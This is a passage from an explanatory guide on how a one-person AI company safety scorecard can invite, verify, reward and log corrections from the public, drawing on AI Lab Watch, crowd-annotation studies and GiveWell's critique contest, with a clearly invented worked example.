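| Investigators can reply to anonymous reports | Adds a sentence to its policy after seeing the draft | 0 to 1 | New disclosure |
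| Reports about executives go to the board | Says this always happens but won't publish the procedure | None | Readers can't check it |
| Covers breaches of the safety framework | Says this item should count for less | None | Concerns weights, not evidence |

Northgate's score rises from 31% to 56%, but only about half of the increase corrects a mistake. The rater can publish both 44%, which counts only what was public on the cut-off date, and 56%, which includes the new disclosure. The 44% is fairer for comparing Northgate with companies that never replied. Publishing the 56% as well gives Northgate credit for improving its policy, and the next edition can check whether the company follows the new policy.

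## Inviting corrections from the public

Northgate has no reason to report a mistake that raised its score, but one of its former contractors might report it. When Stein-Perlman launched his site, he invited readers of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* to tell him "what's wrong/missing", point him to sources and suggest better criteria, in the comments or by private message.

### What readers sent AI Lab Watch

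He announced the site on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The response was quick and friendly but contained few corrections. On the Effective Altruism Forum, ten people left 17 comments, all within six days. Five comments were mostly praise, and five were about getting the site more attention. Hendrycks wrote four of the other seven. Commenters on LessWrong found more faults.

The table sorts the main comments from both forums and compares them with the site as Stein-Perlman rebuilt it in 2025.

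| Type | Comment in 2024 | His reply | Rebuilt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | OpenAI deserves credit for promising a fifth of its computing power to safety | Rejected it, with reasons | No longer relevant, because the team that was to use it had gone |
| Faulty criterion | The deployment rules penalise open weights | Agreed, but expected no score to change | The misuse category covers only models that customers use through the company's own service |
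| Faulty criterion | Google's security is better than its rivals' | Agreed, and asked for criteria that could show it | DeepMind leads on security, with 5% |
| Missing topic | Transparency | Asked what a company could publish | A new category for sharing information about risks |
| Missing topic | How companies act on legislation | Offered to link to a good write-up | No category, but a separate post in September 2025 |
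| Weights | Readers should be able to try their own | Made a spreadsheet, and noticed that the site probably rounded totals down | Unclear |
| Naming | "Lab" makes huge companies sound small | Said he might change it | The text mostly says "companies", but the site kept its name |
| Author | The site gives no information about who runs it | Apparently none | The front page gives his name and his main worry, but no credentials |

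Hendrycks offered a factual correction about OpenAI, but Stein-Perlman had read the company's promise more closely. It covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Companies' computing power grows so fast that this could be a very small share of OpenAI's total by 2027. If the total tripled every year, for example, the promised amount would be about 0.25% of it after four years. Hendrycks answered that he had heard OpenAI employees complain that the safety team got too much. That may have been true, but other readers had no way to check it. A LessWrong commenter later noted that the team no longer existed and asked whether OpenAI's score for its alignment programme should drop to zero, but nobody seems to have replied.

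The only score change that Stein-Perlman reported in these threads followed corrections from an employee of a rated company. *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) lists questions that he had sent to several companies a week earlier, with almost no response. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent him corrections, including that Anthropic meant to keep testing models for dangerous abilities after release, and that a drafting error had led its safety framework to mention only tests during training. Stein-Perlman published these explanations and raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. He had received no substantive corrections from any other company.

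The change may well have been right, but it relied partly on one employee's word. It also applied only to the company whose staff had written in, a distortion that company rebuttals can also cause.

Several parts of the rebuilt site match what readers had asked for. The new misuse category requires safeguards only "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", as Stein-Perlman writes on the front page. This addresses the complaint that the old rules required them for fairly harmless models. The rebuilt site also drops the old headings for training, deployment and internal governance, along with most of the criteria that Hendrycks had disputed.

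It's impossible to say how much of this came from the feedback, because Stein-Perlman rewrote everything at once and doesn't seem to have published a list of changes. Anthropic's total was 48 after the 2024 correction and 27% in July 2025, but the criteria had changed so much that the drop can't be used to judge the company. For the new version, *I made a new safety scorecard* invited readers to use a chat button on the site. The button makes it easy to send a quick remark, but other readers can't see what people reported or how he answered.

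### What a crowd can judge

The public is well suited to finding missed documents, because only one reader has to know that a document exists. If each of 300 readers has a 1% chance of knowing about a particular document, the chance that at least one of them knows is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rater can then open the document and check it, so it hardly matters who sent the link. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, for example, Stein-Perlman asked readers to report any promises missing from his list.

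Scoring the evidence is harder to hand over to a crowd, though it can work. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) tested whether paid online workers could replace experts at reading political texts. Both groups read the same 18,263 sentences from British party manifestos under the same instructions. They decided whether each sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither, then rated its position on a five-point scale, for example from very left to very right. When the researchers combined many workers' answers, they could not distinguish the results from the experts'.

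Benoit and colleagues deliberately kept the task simple. They rejected an older scheme with 56 categories because they thought nobody could write instructions for it that a worldwide crowd would follow reliably. Their method also assumes that workers have no shared bias. For a scorecard, the study supports asking a crowd whether a quoted sentence promises outside testing, but it gives little support for asking whether a company's whole safety plan is adequate.

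Newer evidence is less favourable to crowds. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, coded texts for yes-or-no tasks from 14 political science studies. They gave the same rules to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers, and the workers agreed with the students less than recent models did. Benoit and colleagues pooled many workers' answers on each sentence, which may explain part of the difference, because a single hurried worker can often be wrong.

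Crowd workers disagreed more about the texts that had also divided the students, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the rules for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. The students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, although coding the same texts a second time may have helped. So if readers send a rater contradictory corrections about one criterion, the rater should check the rubric before deciding which readers are wrong.

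On contested subjects, the answers also depend on who is in the crowd. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) compared crowd workers' labels for misogynistic tweets with experts' labels. The workers' political leaning significantly affected how accurately they identified hate speech. They also struggled with finer categories. For tweets that the experts had classed as threats and violent abuse, only 9 of 38 labels matched the experts' category. The workers spent an average of 14 seconds on each tweet in the first phase, so more time might have helped, but it would not necessarily have removed the political effect.

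Votes on a scorecard's weights have the same problem. Suppose that people who worry about rogue AI would give preventing scheming 30% of the total weight, and everyone else would give it 5%. If 80% of the site's readers are worried but only 30% of the public is, the readers' average vote is 25%, while the public's would be 12.5%. Ten thousand more votes from the same kind of reader would make the 25% more precise, but no closer to the public's average. A rater can publish such a poll as a description of the readers, but should not use it to set the weights.

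### Who writes in, and why

Commenting is voluntary, so the number of corrections a company gets depends partly on how many of its fans and critics read the site. AI Lab Watch's readers came largely from forums about AI safety and effective altruism, so they were probably familiar with the same companies as Stein-Perlman and would have missed many of the same documents. The rater can compare the number of corrections per company and spend longer searching for documents about the companies that get none.

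Readers also influence each other. When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, Hatfield-Dodds's question about its many numbers got an agreement score of +4, while Lindström's request to drop the percentages got −14. Lindström was asking for more, but his tone may also have lost him votes, and later readers could see the earlier votes before making up their minds.

Forum votes still have some value, however. A commenter on *Cause Exploration Prizes*, the results of an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, found that nine of the ten essays with the most reader votes had won a prize or an honourable mention, compared with seven of the ten favoured by a prediction market. But another commenter wondered whether an essay's popularity had influenced the judges. If it had, some of this agreement would come from judges deferring to readers rather than reaching the same view independently.

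A private form avoids much of this, because people write their report before they see anyone else's. The rater can publish all the reports after deciding on them. This also protects against organised campaigns, as long as the rater counts evidence instead of messages. The same link sent by 200 people then counts as one correction, and messages that say Northgate deserves better but include no link don't count.

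Employees of the rated companies are often the best-informed readers, so the rater shouldn't ban them from submitting corrections. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, knew things about Anthropic's policies that no outsider could have found. The form should ask whether the sender has ties to any of the companies, and the rater should apply the same standard of evidence to everyone. A web form run by one person can't protect an employee who wants to expose wrongdoing with confidential documents. That employee needs a lawyer, a regulator or an experienced journalist.

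### Paying people to find mistakes

Most readers won't spend a day checking someone else's spreadsheet for free, so GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, offered prizes for criticism of its estimates of how much good each charity does per dollar. It set a deadline of 31 October and planned to announce the winners by 15 December (*Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, 2022).

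The contest drew 49 entries that met the criteria. Two won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each, and the other 39 received $500 each, for a total of $99,500. One of GiveWell's researchers read every entry and logged 100 separate suggestions, so each cost about $1,000 in prizes before anyone had checked whether it was right.

The entries improved GiveWell's analysis more than they changed its recommendations. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate for a water treatment programme by roughly 5–10%. The other argued that GiveWell was likely to favour programmes with uncertain estimates, since some of these look best only because their estimates happen to be too high. GiveWell thought this argument might change how it handled uncertainty in general. It expected the contest to shift some money between programmes but not to change which charities it recommended.

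GiveWell had received a larger correction before the contest began. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should assume the long-term benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell expected this change to lower its estimate for deworming by 10–30%, and thought it would have influenced $2–8 million in funding. It later paid the institute $20,000, partly because the critique had helped to inspire the contest. A rater should be willing to reward good corrections that arrive outside any contest or form.

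Because GiveWell's spreadsheets were hard to follow, some entrants recommended things it was already doing. Others noticed a confusing calculation that staff had fixed months earlier, but the fix had not yet been published. Reports of both kinds don't change a score, but they are useful to a scorecard because they show where readers misunderstand it.

The ERROR programme, which psychologists started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays people to check published papers for errors. Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs if they find errors, with more for serious ones. Authors have to agree to the check. They receive 250 francs for their time, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

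For a scorecard, the fixed fee is the most useful part of this design. Reports from the public can't show how common mistakes are, because nobody knows how many scores readers checked. A rater could pay one careful person a fixed fee, whether or not they find mistakes, to check 50 scores drawn at random. Finding two mistakes would suggest that about 4% of all scores are wrong, though with a sample that small the true share could easily be 1% or 13%. The bonus gives the checker a reason to look harder than a friend would.

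### A procedure, with one correction worked through

Readers can check a score only if the rater has published the source, the quotation and the rule behind it. The correction form then needs five things:

- the company and the criterion
- a link to public evidence, with the exact sentence
- the date on which the evidence became public
- the score that the rubric would give for it
- any ties to the companies on the scorecard

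The rater should set deadlines for themselves, such as a week to acknowledge a report and a month to decide on it. They should record each decision in a public log with the old score, the new score and the reason. If a reader or the company still disagrees, an outsider whom the rater chose in advance should read the rule and the evidence and decide the case. This could be someone who runs another scorecard, provided they have no ties to the company.

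The numbers in this example are invented. Northgate is second with a total of 41.3, and Eastmoor is third with 41.0. Whistleblower protection counts for 8% of the total. After the companies' replies, Northgate has 3.5 out of 8 points (43.75%) on this criterion, based on what was public by 31 March. Half a point of that is for its promise that, from 1 March, non-disparagement agreements would no longer cover safety.

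On 6 May a former contractor fills in the form and links to a court filing that has been public since 28 March. The filing contains an agreement that Northgate and a departing employee signed on 10 March. The agreement still forbids the employee to criticise the company's safety work. The rater confirms that the filing is on the court's website and removes the half point. Northgate now has 3 points out of 8, or 37.5%.

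change in total = 8% × (37.5 − 43.75) = −0.5 points

This puts Northgate at 40.8, just behind Eastmoor. Before changing the table, the rater has to search court records for the other companies, because otherwise only Northgate would be judged on that kind of evidence. The rater finds nothing. Northgate then objects that someone had used an old template by mistake. The outsider decides that the item concerns what the agreements contain, whatever the reason, so the new score stands.

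| Log entry | |
|---|---|
| Received and decided | 6 May and 27 May |
| Item | Non-disparagement agreements do not cover safety concerns |
| Evidence | Court filing, with a link and a saved copy |
| Reporter's ties | Former Northgate contractor (included with her consent) |
| Item score | ½ to 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 44% to 38% |
| Total and rank | 41.3 to 40.8, second to third |
| Cause | Rater missed public evidence |
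| Dispute | Northgate objected, and the outsider kept the change |

A lone rater can afford only small rewards, perhaps $25 for any confirmed error plus $100 for each point by which it changes a company's total. The contractor would receive $75. The rate has to be the same whether a correction raises or lowers a score, and people shouldn't earn money by raising their own employer's score. Tying the reward to the change in the total encourages readers to check the heavily weighted criteria, where mistakes do the most damage, while the random check covers the rest.

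### The time it takes

A one-person project needs time more than money to handle corrections from the public. If the rater received 100 suggestions, as GiveWell did, and spent half an hour on each, that would take 50 hours. If 20 were right, and each meant checking the same point for six other companies at ten minutes per company, that would add 20 hours. Replies from the companies could take about as long to handle, so suggestions and replies together might take more than three weeks of full-time work.

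Even well-run projects are likely to take time to respond to corrections. When Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score to 48, he noted in *Questions for labs* that he had not yet resolved all of Hatfield-Dodds's feedback. GiveWell has a whole research staff, but its response to a contest entry on iron fortification and its plan for handling uncertainty came roughly six months or more after the prizes, according to the EA Forum topic page *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*.

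The rater can save time by returning incomplete forms and dealing first with reports that could change the ranking. A criterion worth 0.5% of the total can change a company's score by at most half a point, so most reports about it can wait. Rewards encourage people to send dozens of plausible corrections written by a language model. The rater can reject any whose quotation doesn't appear in the linked source. A volunteer could remove duplicates, but the rater still has to make the decisions.

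If the rater runs out of time, it is better to close the form than to leave reports unanswered. When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, he put a notice on the front page and wrote that he might return or hand the site to someone else. A successor would need the scores, sources and past corrections in a downloadable, reusable format, so the rater should publish them that way while the project is still running.
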